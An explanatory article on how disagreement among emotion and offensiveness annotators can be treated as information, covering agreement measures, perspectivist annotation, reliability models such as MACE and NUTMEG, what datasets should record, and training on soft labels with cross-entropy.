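# Annotator Disagreement on Emotion and Offensiveness as Information: Soft Labels, Individual Annotators and Cultural Differences

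## What happens when annotators disagree about an emotion?

In emotion annotation, people label texts, images or recordings with emotions so that a computer program can learn to predict labels for new material. These people are called annotators (or "raters" in some sources), and each text, image or recording is an item. Developers use such programs for tasks such as analysing customer feedback or making chatbots respond more suitably. Moderation systems learn to detect offensiveness in the same way, from posts that annotators have marked as hateful or harmless.

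Annotators often disagree, and dataset creators have usually kept the most common answer and dropped the others. Over the past decade or so, a growing number of researchers have objected that the dropped answers carry information, some of it about the people who gave them. For example, if people in one country read a sentence as a joke and people in another read it as a criticism, keeping only the more common answer removes the other reading from the data used to train a model.

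### How an emotion dataset is made

*Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to make a labelled dataset. The makers choose the items, define what they want to measure, and write a list of labels with guidelines. Several people then label each item. The makers calculate how far these people agree, then combine their answers into one label per item.

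Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) built *GoEmotions* from 58,009 short English comments on Reddit. They chose 27 emotions, plus "neutral", to cover what people express in the comments while keeping overlap between labels low. Three annotators labelled each comment, and two more joined when the three had no label in common. Annotators saw only the comment, not its author or forum. They could tick several emotions, but only those they felt reasonably confident about.

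At least two annotators chose the same label for 94% of the comments, but at least three did so for only 31%. Agreement between two people out of three or five is a fairly low bar, so the 31% figure probably gives a better sense of how much room there was for different answers. Agreement was highest for gratitude, admiration and amusement, and lowest for grief and nervousness.

The most common way to combine annotators' answers is a majority vote, which keeps the label that most of an item's annotators chose (the majority label) and discards the rest. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) attributes the method's popularity partly to speed and cost, since nobody has to bring the annotators back to discuss their answers.

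In an invented example, ten people say which emotion the sentence "You finally made it on time" expresses. Of the seven from country A, six say amusement and one says anger. All three from country B say anger. The majority label is amusement, by six votes to four, which leaves out the emotion that everyone from country B chose.

This can happen even if every annotator in the example is careful. If the recruiter had hired seven people from country B and three from country A, with country B still unanimous, the label would have been anger. So the label depends on the annotator pool, the people who label a dataset, as well as on the sentence. In GoEmotions, the annotators were 82 native English speakers from India, who were reading comments from a site whose users skew young and male. Demszky and colleagues defend this choice in a footnote, citing earlier work in which the emotion judgments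 of Indian and US English speakers largely fell along the same dimensions. This is somewhat reassuring, but two groups can sort emotions along the same dimensions and still place a particular sentence differently.

### Whose emotion?

Annotators sometimes disagree because they understand the question "which emotion?" differently. It can mean at least three things: the emotion the writer expresses, the emotion the annotator feels on reading, or the emotion most people would feel. A dataset is hard to interpret unless its makers say which of these they asked for. An "emotional reading" is any emotion that one person finds in an item or feels in response to it.

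Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, describes a speaker, Sarah, who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but Sarah may be a newsreader reporting it. An annotator who answers "sadness" and one who answers "neutral" may understand the sentence the same way and differ only over whether the question was about the war or about Sarah. Labeling can be harder still when the speaker describes someone else's emotion. If Drew reports that Jamie could not stop gushing about a television episode, the enthusiasm is Jamie's, and Drew's own view is unknown.

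Readers may feel different emotions from the writer and from each other. Buechel and Hahn (2022), in *EmoBank*, give the example of the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final". The journalist who wrote it may have felt nothing in particular, while Italian and French readers would feel very different things. More careful annotation would not make these readers give the same answer, and it would be odd to want them to.

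Buechel and Hahn collected separate labels for the writer's and the reader's emotions on about 10,000 English sentences, with five annotators for each version of the task. Annotators used five-point scales to rate how pleasant the emotion was, how excited the person was and how much in control they felt. However, the instructions for the reader version told annotators to rate what an average reader would feel, not what they felt themselves. Buechel and Hahn chose this wording because it gave them firmer grounds for excluding untrustworthy workers.

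Asking about the average reader makes cultural differences harder to study, because annotators have to predict other people's reactions. An annotator who would personally be angry may answer "amused" because she believes most people would be, so her own reaction is never recorded. The average reader is also poorly defined, since the workers came from six English-speaking countries and each may have pictured someone from their own. Buechel and Hahn found that individual ratings correlated slightly better with the averaged rating in the reader version (0.63 against 0.61), and they recommend the reader's perspective partly for that reason. But those ratings were guesses at a typical reaction, so the result does not establish that readers' own reactions are any more alike than their judgments of the writer.

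### Why low agreement looked like bad data

Before combining labels, researchers measure how often annotators agree and correct for the agreement expected by chance. Two people who both answer "amusement" most of the time will often agree even if neither looks at the items.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. It takes the share of items on which they agreed and subtracts the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. It then divides this difference by its largest possible value. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each answer "amusement" for 80% of items and "anger" for 20%, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 16 divided by 32, or only 0.5. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups.

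Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement in the data to the disagreement expected if the same labels were randomly reassigned to the items. It works with any number of annotators and with missing answers. On a rating scale, it can also give more weight to a gap between 1 and 5 than to a gap between 1 and 2.

These measures became a test of quality because of the assumption that every item has one correct label. If that is true, two annotators who differ cannot both be right, so disagreement is a count of errors. Low agreement then means that the annotators needed more training or that the task was poorly defined. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, trace the practice to this "ideal of truth". The assumption does no harm for many questions, such as whether a photograph contains a bird.

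Mohammad notes that annotators agree significantly less about emotions than about, for example, which words in a sentence are nouns. In an emotion-recognition study by Cabitza and colleagues, annotators on average matched the majority label less than half the time, so that label usually differed from an individual annotator's judgment. They found clearly less disagreement among 13 experts reading 427 radiological images, but no expert matched the majority on more than 89% of cases.

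The invented example shows how a single agreement figure can hide a difference between countries. Ten annotators form 45 pairs, and 21 of those pairs (47%) gave the same answer. Within country A, 15 of 21 pairs agreed, and within country B, all three did, but only three of the 21 cross-country pairs agreed. A researcher who saw only the 47% would consider the item bad and might delete it, although the breakdown shows two groups that are each fairly consistent.

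### From noise to perspectives

Aroyo and Welty argued against the idea of a single correct answer using medical texts, where one might expect it to hold. One example sentence describes patients who received a contrast agent and show signs of a disease. Some annotators said that the sentence expressed a cause, others a side effect, and both answers look reasonable. Aroyo and Welty use such disagreement to measure whether a sentence is vague, two labels are hard to tell apart, or a worker is doing a poor job. In their experiments, the spread of answers stabilized at around 15 workers per sentence, far more than the three or five that emotion datasets tend to have.

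They also criticized the standard remedy of writing longer guidelines. One set of official guidelines for labelling relations in text told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence saying she had left. Such a rule increases agreement without improving the labels.

Aroyo and Welty were mainly concerned with what disagreement reveals about sentences and labels. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, gave more weight to the annotators. They attributed disagreement to differences between individuals, ambiguity in the item and the circumstances of the moment (the same person may answer differently on another day). In their view, culture, age and gender explain part of the individual differences, but never all of them. Their main complaint was that researchers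 had begun to train models on many answers per item but still scored them against a single answer.

Basile and colleagues cite a proposal to test models only on items that annotators agree about, which would at least give clean scores. They reply that the scores would be better because the hard items had been removed. That seems right for emotion, where contested items are a large part of the subject. It is less obviously right for tasks in which most disagreement comes from carelessness.

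Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that two differing views cannot both hold. The term covers plausible differences, whether they come from ambiguity, an annotator's uncertainty, real differences of opinion or several answers being correct. It excludes slips of attention, which count as errors. In practice, errors are hard to tell apart from plausible variation because labels don't come marked as either, and Plank lists separating errors from signal as an open problem.

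The wider movement is called perspectivism, the view that researchers should keep annotators' differing judgments and use them in both training and evaluation. In a paper first circulated as a preprint in 2021, Cabitza and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version. A weakly perspectivist project gathers many judgments per item but may still reduce them to one label. This includes projects in which experts meet to discuss their views and then agree on an answer. A strongly perspectivist project keeps all the judgments when it trains or tests a model. The simplest method is to copy the item once for each judgment, so the invented sentence would enter the training data ten times, six times with the label "amusement" and four times with "anger". Another is to train on a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer.

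Later authors define the weak version differently. For Frenda and colleagues, it means collecting and analysing disaggregated labels, which are each annotator's own answers. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which studies reactions to political images, equates it with the belief that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it. Cabitza and colleagues do not require that belief. In their account, a researcher can accept that annotators differ without anyone being wrong and still need one label because the system has to give one output.

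Reviews differ on how far research has moved away from the single consensus label. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works and find methods moving towards predicting the whole spread of answers. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on annotation from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, still describe a "consensus trap" that treats disagreement as technical noise. A disaggregated dataset, which includes each annotator's own labels, would preserve the four votes for anger in the invented example. But it would connect three of them with country B only if its makers had also recorded where the annotators came from, and Frenda and colleagues found that few do.

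### Guidelines that invite a view and guidelines that impose one

How much annotators disagree also depends on their instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive guidelines, which invite annotators to give their own view, from prescriptive guidelines, which tell them to apply one standard written by the dataset's makers.

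An experiment on hate speech compared descriptive annotation, which asks for annotators' own views, with prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a given standard. Sixty annotators, randomly split into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive question but received only a short definition.

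| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive question, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking the control group about "criteria" had no effect by itself, and people who had only a definition seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. The detailed rules produced the agreement. In the descriptive group, raw agreement was 73.9% but kappa was only 0.20, because kappa corrects for chance; the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. Annotators were randomly assigned and labelled identical posts, so better annotators or clearer texts can hardly explain the rise in kappa from 0.20 to 0.78. A high kappa may therefore show only that people followed instructions.

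This somewhat qualifies Aroyo and Welty's criticism of detailed guidelines. A platform enforcing a published policy needs labels that follow it, so disagreement does indicate a mistake or a gap in the rules. A researcher who wants to know how people react needs descriptive guidelines, under which a low kappa is a finding about the task. Röttger and colleagues regard both approaches as legitimate but object to the common practice of choosing neither, which produces a dataset that is neither a survey of opinions nor labeled to a standard.

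For the invented sentence, a prescriptive guideline might require annotators to label teasing as amusement. The three people from country B would then probably answer "amusement" too, and agreement would be high. Even a disaggregated dataset would lack their own reading, because they never had the chance to give it. Descriptive guidelines avoid this but have the problems of an opinion survey. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on one item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators from the relevant population. They cite one study that collected toxicity judgments from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

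## How can a different reading be told from a mistake?

Descriptive guidelines provide no written standard for identifying mistakes. Someone who labels "You finally made it on time" as anger may have heard a reproach or may have clicked the wrong box, and the label looks the same either way. Researchers who want to keep disagreement therefore need other evidence of its source. They can find some of it in the pattern of answers across many items, but for the rest they have to go back to the annotators.

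### What different kinds of disagreement look like

Labels differ because of ambiguity, carelessness and real differences between readers. They also differ because emotion words overlap, some people want stronger evidence than others before they tick a label, and some leave items blank.

| Source of disagreement | What it tends to look like in the data |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | Answers scatter on particular items, whoever labels them |
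| Overlapping emotion words | The same two labels keep appearing as alternatives, or together |
| Different thresholds | One annotator ticks more labels than others do on the same items |
| Different readings | An annotator or group departs from the others in a consistent direction |
| Inattention | Answers have little to do with the item: random, or always the same |
| Missing answers | Blanks, often concentrated in one annotator |

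The categories in the table are less separate than they look. Two readings are often possible because the sentence is ambiguous, and if the form has only tick boxes, an annotator with a strict threshold looks the same as one who skipped the question.

Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, looked for such patterns in three sets of labels. They call the patterns "signatures" rather than "causes" because they analysed existing annotations instead of running an experiment.

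Three research assistants read the whole of Ernest Hemingway's novella *The Old Man and the Sea*, then labelled it in order, in 1,677 units of roughly a sentence each. They could give each unit up to three of eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) or mark it "no emotion". Krippendorff's alpha for the individual emotions ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. A project that used alpha as a quality test would have thrown these labels away.

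Two of the assistants, annotators 1 and 3, labelled most of the novella. They gave the same first label on 42% of units but had at least one label in common on 62%. The order of the labels had no meaning, so comparing only first labels understates their agreement. But some overlap is expected by chance. Both gave about two labels per unit, and two people who each picked two of the eight emotions at random would share at least one 46% of the time.

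### Which labels go together

To find out which labels the two annotators used as alternatives, Öhman and colleagues calculated a ratio known as lift. It compares how often annotator 3 chose emotion y on the units where annotator 1 chose emotion x with how often annotator 3 chose y overall:

lift = P(annotator 3 chose y, given that annotator 1 chose x) / P(annotator 3 chose y)

A lift of 1 means that annotator 3 was no more or less likely to choose y when annotator 1 chose x. If annotator 3 used "disgust" on 10% of all units but on 24% of the units that annotator 1 labelled "anger", the lift would be 2.4.

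The real figure for anger and disgust was 2.41, and it was 1.56 when annotator 1 chose disgust and annotator 3 chose anger. The same ratio can be calculated within one person's labels to measure how often that person gives two emotions to the same unit. Annotator 1 combined anger and disgust far more often than chance would predict (2.31), and annotator 3 somewhat more often (1.24). So when one of them wrote "anger" and the other "disgust", they may well have understood the passage the same way. The two words overlap considerably in meaning, and a form that allowed only one of them would have recorded this overlap as disagreement.

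Fear and anticipation showed a different pattern. Where annotator 1 chose fear, annotator 3 chose anticipation more often than usual (a lift of 1.52), yet each of them combined the two emotions less often than chance would predict (0.88 and 0.80). That fits passages about approaching danger, where a reader can find either dread or expectation but tends to pick one. The evidence is weaker than for anger and disgust, because annotator 3 was not more likely than usual to choose fear where annotator 1 chose anticipation (0.87), and several other pairs, such as anger and sadness, had a higher lift. With 64 combinations of labels to compare, some will look related by chance.

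Annotators also differed in which emotions they thought compatible. Annotator 1 never gave anger and joy to the same unit, while annotator 3 did so more often than chance would predict (1.31). Annotator 3 used slightly more labels overall, 2.21 per labelled unit against 2.06, so the difference could come from a lower threshold for assigning labels or from a different idea of what anger and joy are.

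These explanations can be separated in GoEmotions because the dataset is large and each of its 82 raters has a code that stays the same across items. Öhman and colleagues compared the number of labels each rater gave with the average from other raters on the same comments. Thresholds for giving a label varied only a little for most raters. Half of the 76 raters with enough data fell between 0.12 labels below that average and 0.10 above it. One rater gave nearly two labels more than the others, and the next highest gave 0.71 more.

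They then measured how often each rater ticked both emotions in six neighbouring pairs, such as sadness and grief, after adjusting for how generously that rater applied labels overall. Raters still differed, and one who often ticked both emotions in one pair might rarely do so in another. Chance alone would produce some variation, and only a second round with the same raters could show that these boundaries are stable. But the result suggests that "generous" and "strict" are too crude to describe how people use emotion words.

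The three readers of Hemingway were all women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and members of the same research group. If people this similar disagree this much, different labels from one reader from country A and one from country B are not evidence that the countries differ. To support a claim about culture, a study has to show that people differ more between groups than within them.

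### Blanks, and the strength of an emotion

Missing answers can distort an agreement figure even more than overlapping words. They accounted for most of the apparent disagreement between annotator 2 and the others. Annotator 2 labelled only 184 of the novella's 1,677 units and almost never added a second label. Agreement was measured by macro-F1, which averages the overlap for each emotion on a scale from 0 to 1. Annotator 2 scored about 0.08 with each of the others across the whole novella, but 0.39 with annotator 1 and 0.38 with annotator 3 on the 184 units alone.

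Annotator 2 had apparently labelled passages that were easier to agree on, since annotators 1 and 3 also agreed with each other more on those 184 units (0.49, up from 0.38). The higher figures are therefore not necessarily the true ones. Dropping such an annotator may not help a project either. In earlier modelling experiments that Öhman and colleagues cite, leaving annotator 2 out slightly lowered the models' F1 scores.

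Annotators can also agree that an emotion is present but disagree about how strong it is. In *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) collected emotion labels in 28 languages and published the individual answers along with the combined ones. Annotators rated each emotion from 0 (absent) to 3 (high intensity). The English part has 122 annotators and between 5 and 30 ratings for each of its roughly 5,650 texts, far more than most emotion datasets.

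Ratings like these make it possible to measure disagreement about whether an emotion is present separately from disagreement about how strong it is. For presence, Öhman and colleagues divided the ratings into zero and above zero and calculated their entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when the group splits evenly. For strength, they used only the ratings above zero and measured how far apart these were on average. Disagreement about presence ranged from 0.22 for anger to 0.46 for fear or anxiety, while disagreement about strength was between 0.17 and 0.22 for every emotion. The two scales are not comparable, but the contrast suggests that, at least for fear, the difficult judgment is whether the emotion is present at all.

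Some of the variation in presence may reflect how often each emotion occurs. A rare emotion will get a low average entropy, because nearly everyone rates it 0 on nearly every text. The low figure for anger therefore does not by itself show that people find anger easy to recognise.

BRIGHTER's combined labels lose this distinction. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators rated it above 0 and the average rating is above 0.5. If four out of ten annotators find mild anger and rate it 1, the average is 0.4 and the label is "no anger". If only two of the ten find anger but both rate it 3, the average is 0.6 and the text counts as angry. Fewer annotators noticed anger in the second text, but you can see this only in the individual ratings.

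### Asking the same person again

If a woman from country B labels the invented sentence as anger today and again in two weeks, that is some evidence that she meant it. Researchers rarely check this. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found that of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, only 56 reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. In many of those, annotators answered the repeated question within the same session, when they may have remembered their first answer.

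They ran their own small study with US crowdworkers on Prolific. It covered four tasks with 50 items each, including judging whether a post is offensive and whether a text is positive, negative or objective. Sixteen people completed all the tasks twice, two weeks apart.

| Task | Agreement with another annotator | Agreement with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 68.3% | 74.4% |
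| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

On the offensiveness task, annotators repeated their earlier answer 74% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so flipping a coin each time would produce a match about half the time. Annotators agreed with themselves only six percentage points more often than they agreed with each other, so a good deal of the apparent disagreement between people on these posts could come from individuals changing their own answers. The study chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and agreement would probably be higher on ordinary items. An earlier study of hate speech on the same platform found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%. None of the four tasks asked for emotion labels.

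Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to sort items. If people disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, the item is probably a matter of perspective. If they also disagree with themselves, it is ambiguous, too difficult or badly annotated. Their test did not support this scheme. Two researchers read the items and labelled each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these labels were not significantly related to the agreement figures. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, so it is unclear whether the problem was the scheme or the labels used to test it.

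Repeating a question also can't always distinguish a different reading from a mistake. An annotator who answers "neutral" to everything without reading is perfectly consistent, while one who changes her mind about a teasing remark may have read it carefully both times and found it balanced between two readings. Repetition works best for checking particular labels that a researcher already has reason to doubt.

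### Asking annotators to defend their labels

Besides answering the same question twice, annotators can explain each label and later judge the explanations, as they did in *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second statement is true, false or undetermined given the first. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and said whether each one made sense.

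In this scheme, a label is an error if no one who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. In one pair of statements, the first was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator marked the second as false because the first gives a price in cents. On second reading, the annotator rejected this explanation, presumably because a lowest price doesn't determine the highest. The label therefore counted as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

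Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. Of the 878 different labels that the pairs had received, 129 (15%) turned out to be errors. Removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but each pair still had an average of 1.5 labels that at least one annotator stood by. Errors and real variation were both common, often on the same item, and neither accounts for all the disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) later reused the data to separate the difficulty of each item from differences between annotators, which is possible because the same people judged everything twice.

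Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried keeping a label only if at least two of the other three annotators approved it. This raised alpha to 0.69, but it brings back majority voting at a later stage. In the invented example, the three people from country B would have to convince colleagues from country A that "You finally made it on time" is angry, and might well fail. Letting people judge their own labels reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The annotators had just read everyone else's reasons, and some may have given up a label that wasn't a mistake because someone else argued well for a different reading.

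The method is also harder to apply to emotion. Annotators can recognise a mistake in their own argument about the price of a newspaper insert, but "It sounded sarcastic to me" is hard to refute, so people would probably stand by most of their emotion labels. The method should still catch misclicks and misread sentences, since an annotator who meant to tick "joy" will not defend "grief". However, it takes a lot of time. For 500 items, the four annotators each spent about 26 hours on the labels and explanations and another 15 on the judgments.

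### When a reliability model meets a minority

Most projects can't afford to ask twice, and rely on statistics to decide whom to trust. A widely used tool is MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed to detect crowdworkers who click through tasks for the money. Such workers are known as spammers. The model rests on a simple account of where labels come from:

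1. Each item has one true label, T.
2. Each annotator j makes an effort on a given item with probability θ (theta), which is that annotator's trustworthiness.
3. An annotator who makes an effort always gives the true label.
4. An annotator who makes no effort answers from habit, for example by always choosing the first option. The habit, ξ (xi), is the same for every item.

The probability that annotator j gives answer a is therefore

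P(a) = θ × [1 if a = T, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × ξ(a)

T, θ and ξ are unknown beforehand, so the software searches for the values that best account for all the labels together. People who usually agree with others get a high θ, and their answers then carry more weight in deciding what the true labels are. On three language tasks with known correct answers, θ had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the share of items an annotator got right. The correlation was between 0.73 and 0.81 for average agreement with other annotators.

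Hovy and colleagues admit that annotators who try can still get the answer wrong. They wanted a simple model that could account for careless labels. It does this well for questions with one correct answer, but step 1 is a problem for emotion.

Suppose the ten people in the invented example label 100 sentences. The seven from country A always agree. The three from country B agree with them on 60 sentences and share a different answer on the other 40. MACE allows only one true label per sentence, so it will choose country A's answer and treat the 40 differing answers as lack of effort. The three people from country B will get a θ of about 0.6 at best, although none of them was ever careless. Their answers will count for less than they would in a simple vote, and a researcher who removed everyone below 0.7 would delete country B from the dataset.

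Something similar happens with real annotators. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested MACE and two other filters on data in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. They considered 22 datasets, but only two still had the spammers' answers and enough annotators per item. One was a harmful-language dataset with 123 annotators, 19 of them spammers. The other was a survey of crowdworkers' opinions with 207 respondents, 40 of them spammers.

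The filters did little good. In the opinion survey, none of them ever told spammers from honest respondents more accurately than removing nobody. In the harmful-language data, MACE and a filter based on Cohen's kappa gave a small improvement, which was largest when they removed only the worst-scoring 2 to 4% of annotators. When they removed more than about 5%, all the methods moved the average label away from that of the honest annotators, and they often removed people who merely disagreed.

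Fleisig and colleagues trace this partly to a mistaken view of how spammers answer. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. Those who stood out were less random than honest annotators, giving nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always answers "not harmful" will often agree with the majority, because that answer is common. A thoughtful dissenter agrees with the majority less often and so looks like the worse annotator. MACE accounts for annotators' habits, so it would be expected to handle fixed answers well. It handled them better than the other filters in the harmful-language data, but not in the survey.

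### One truth per group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) is an attempt to repair MACE for this situation. It keeps nearly all of the model but gives each item a separate true label for each group of annotators. The researcher defines the groups, and in the model an annotator who makes an effort gives their own group's true label. In the example with 100 sentences, country B's 40 differing answers match country B's true labels, so its three annotators keep a high θ. If one of them started clicking at random, that person's answers would no longer match the other two's, and their θ would fall.

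Ivey and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated annotators, whose true opinions and carelessness they had set themselves. A minority group made up 20% of the annotators, and each of the 500 items had five labels. NUTMEG's estimates of trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's opinions, while the older methods became less accurate for the minority as the groups disagreed more often.

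This is encouraging, but the simulated annotators behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, with one opinion per group and random errors. In cultural comparisons, NUTMEG can make two similar groups look more different than they are, because it overestimated how often groups disagreed when they hardly ever did. It also needs enough people from each group. With a minority of 30%, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's opinions, but with a minority of 10%, even 15 labels per item were too few. Recruiting more people from the small group would help more than recruiting more people in general.

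Results on real labels were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings, and grouped annotators by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's answers better than models trained on MACE's labels or on unfiltered labels. For offensiveness, they found no significant difference and concluded that opinions in that data did not vary systematically by group. Fleisig and colleagues mention that POPQUORN's creators had already excluded annotators with low MACE scores, which may also explain the result, since it could have removed some consistent dissenters before NUTMEG was applied. Neither task involved emotion labels or a comparison between countries.

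NUTMEG can also mistake a different reading within a group for an error. One of the seven people from country A labelled "You finally made it on time" as anger. With countries as groups, NUTMEG would set country A's true label to amusement and attribute that person's answer to carelessness, as MACE would. This is a concern because the annotators in the Hemingway study differed a good deal, even though almost any scheme would have put them in the same group. For emotion, NUTMEG's estimates are probably more useful for deciding which annotators to look at more closely than which labels to delete.

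### What a dataset has to record

None of these checks is possible if the dataset's makers kept only the final labels, and the share of votes for each label (a soft label) is not enough either. Öhman and colleagues give an example with three annotators, where fear has two votes and anticipation has one. One person may have chosen both emotions, another only fear, and the last "no emotion". Or two people may have chosen fear and the third anticipation. The shares are identical, although in the first case the emotions occur together and in the second they are competing readings. The shares would also be the same if the last person in the first case had left the item blank and the software had counted that as a "no".

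A dataset that is meant to support questions about culture should therefore include at least the following:

- **A stable code for each annotator.** The GoEmotions analysis of strict and generous raters depended on having one. The same analysis was impossible for BRIGHTER's English ratings, because the release does not show which ratings came from the same person.
- **Each annotator's country and language.** Without them, NUTMEG has no culture groups to work with. The two need separate entries, since people in different countries may share a language and still read a sentence differently.
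- **The exact question.** BRIGHTER asked what most people would think the speaker felt, whereas GoEmotions asked what the writer expressed.
- **Separate entries for "no emotion", "unsure" and "no answer".** Demszky and colleagues told GoEmotions raters to choose "neutral" if they were not certain that the text expressed any emotion. About a quarter of all labels in the dataset are "neutral", and there is no way to find out how many of them mean "I don't know". Raters could also mark a comment as too unclear to label, and some never did so while one did for about 13% of comments.

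Keeping excluded annotators' answers, with the reason for each exclusion, would also help. Fleisig and colleagues could use only two of 22 datasets, largely because these answers had been lost or deleted from others. In those cases, nobody can now check whether the excluded people were careless or read the material differently.

However, each of these entries makes annotators easier to identify. Removing names does not solve this, because a stable code links everything a person has labelled. A long record of what someone finds offensive may reveal a lot about their politics or religion. The risk is greatest where the data would be most valuable for cultural research. BRIGHTER had only three annotators each for Igbo, Emakhuwa and several other languages, and it recruited speakers directly for languages that crowdsourcing platforms did not cover well. In a pool of three, an age and a gender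 may be enough for a colleague to work out who gave which answers.

Ivey and colleagues recognise that NUTMEG may lead projects to collect more personal data, but think that representing different groups better is worth it. Prabhakaran, Davani and Diaz argued generally for releasing annotator-level labels in 2021, and Öhman and colleagues say their own position is essentially the same. The case seems strong for the labels but weaker for a full personal profile. A random code for each annotator, used in only one dataset and published with country and language, allows most of the comparisons in this field and reveals fairly little in a pool of a hundred people. Age, gender and education are worth publishing if the pool is large and someone has a use for them. They add almost nothing to an analysis of three annotators, which is too few to estimate the effect of age, so a project that small could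 leave them out or share them only with researchers who agree to keep them confidential.

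## What does a soft label keep, and what does it lose?

A project that has kept every annotator's answers still has to turn them into something a model can learn from. The simplest option is the soft label. If n annotators pick one emotion each and n_k of them pick emotion k, the share for that emotion is

q_k = n_k / n

The soft label for "You finally made it on time" is 0.6 for amusement and 0.4 for anger. The majority label has the same form, with 1 for amusement and 0 for anger, so switching between them usually takes little extra programming.

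Soft labels also avoid the problem of ties. *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark for speech emotion recognition, gives the example of a recording that one of five listeners finds neutral, two find angry and two find sad. The soft label is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A majority vote needs an extra rule to choose between anger and sadness. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) points out that once the tie is broken, a model can count as wrong for favouring the losing emotion, even though just as many listeners chose it.

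### How a model learns from the shares

A classifier gives each emotion k a probability p_k, and the probabilities add up to 1. Training changes the model step by step to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the target. The usual loss for this kind of model is cross-entropy, where Σ means a sum over all the emotions:

loss = −Σ q_k log p_k

The table gives this loss for the invented sentence at four possible outputs, using natural logarithms.

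| Model's probability of amusement | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, the loss always falls as the model becomes more certain of amusement. This pushes models towards false confidence about items that people find ambiguous, which is why *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) criticises majority labels. With the soft label, the loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of amusement. This loss is lowest at p = 0.6, the only point where its slope, −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), is zero.

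The same is true for any number of emotions, because cross-entropy is the sum of two parts:

−Σ q_k log p_k = −Σ q_k log q_k + Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k)

The first part depends only on the annotators, so training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when every p_k equals q_k. The best output is therefore the annotators' shares.

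Training on a separate copy of the sentence for each judgment is equivalent to training on the soft label, because the average loss over the ten copies is −(6 log p_amusement + 4 log p_anger)/10, which is also the soft-label loss.

A model uses one set of parameters for thousands of sentences, so it will rarely match the share of annotators who chose each label for each sentence. Its output for a new sentence is best read as a guess about how the people who labelled the training data would have split.

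### Several emotions and different strengths

If annotators can tick several emotions, the shares may add up to more than 1, and the model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each emotion. The share q_k is then the proportion of annotators who ticked emotion k. The loss for that emotion is binary cross-entropy:

loss_k = −[q_k log p_k + (1 − q_k) log(1 − p_k)]

It is lowest when p_k = q_k, for the same reason as before. Developers add up or average the losses for all the emotions.

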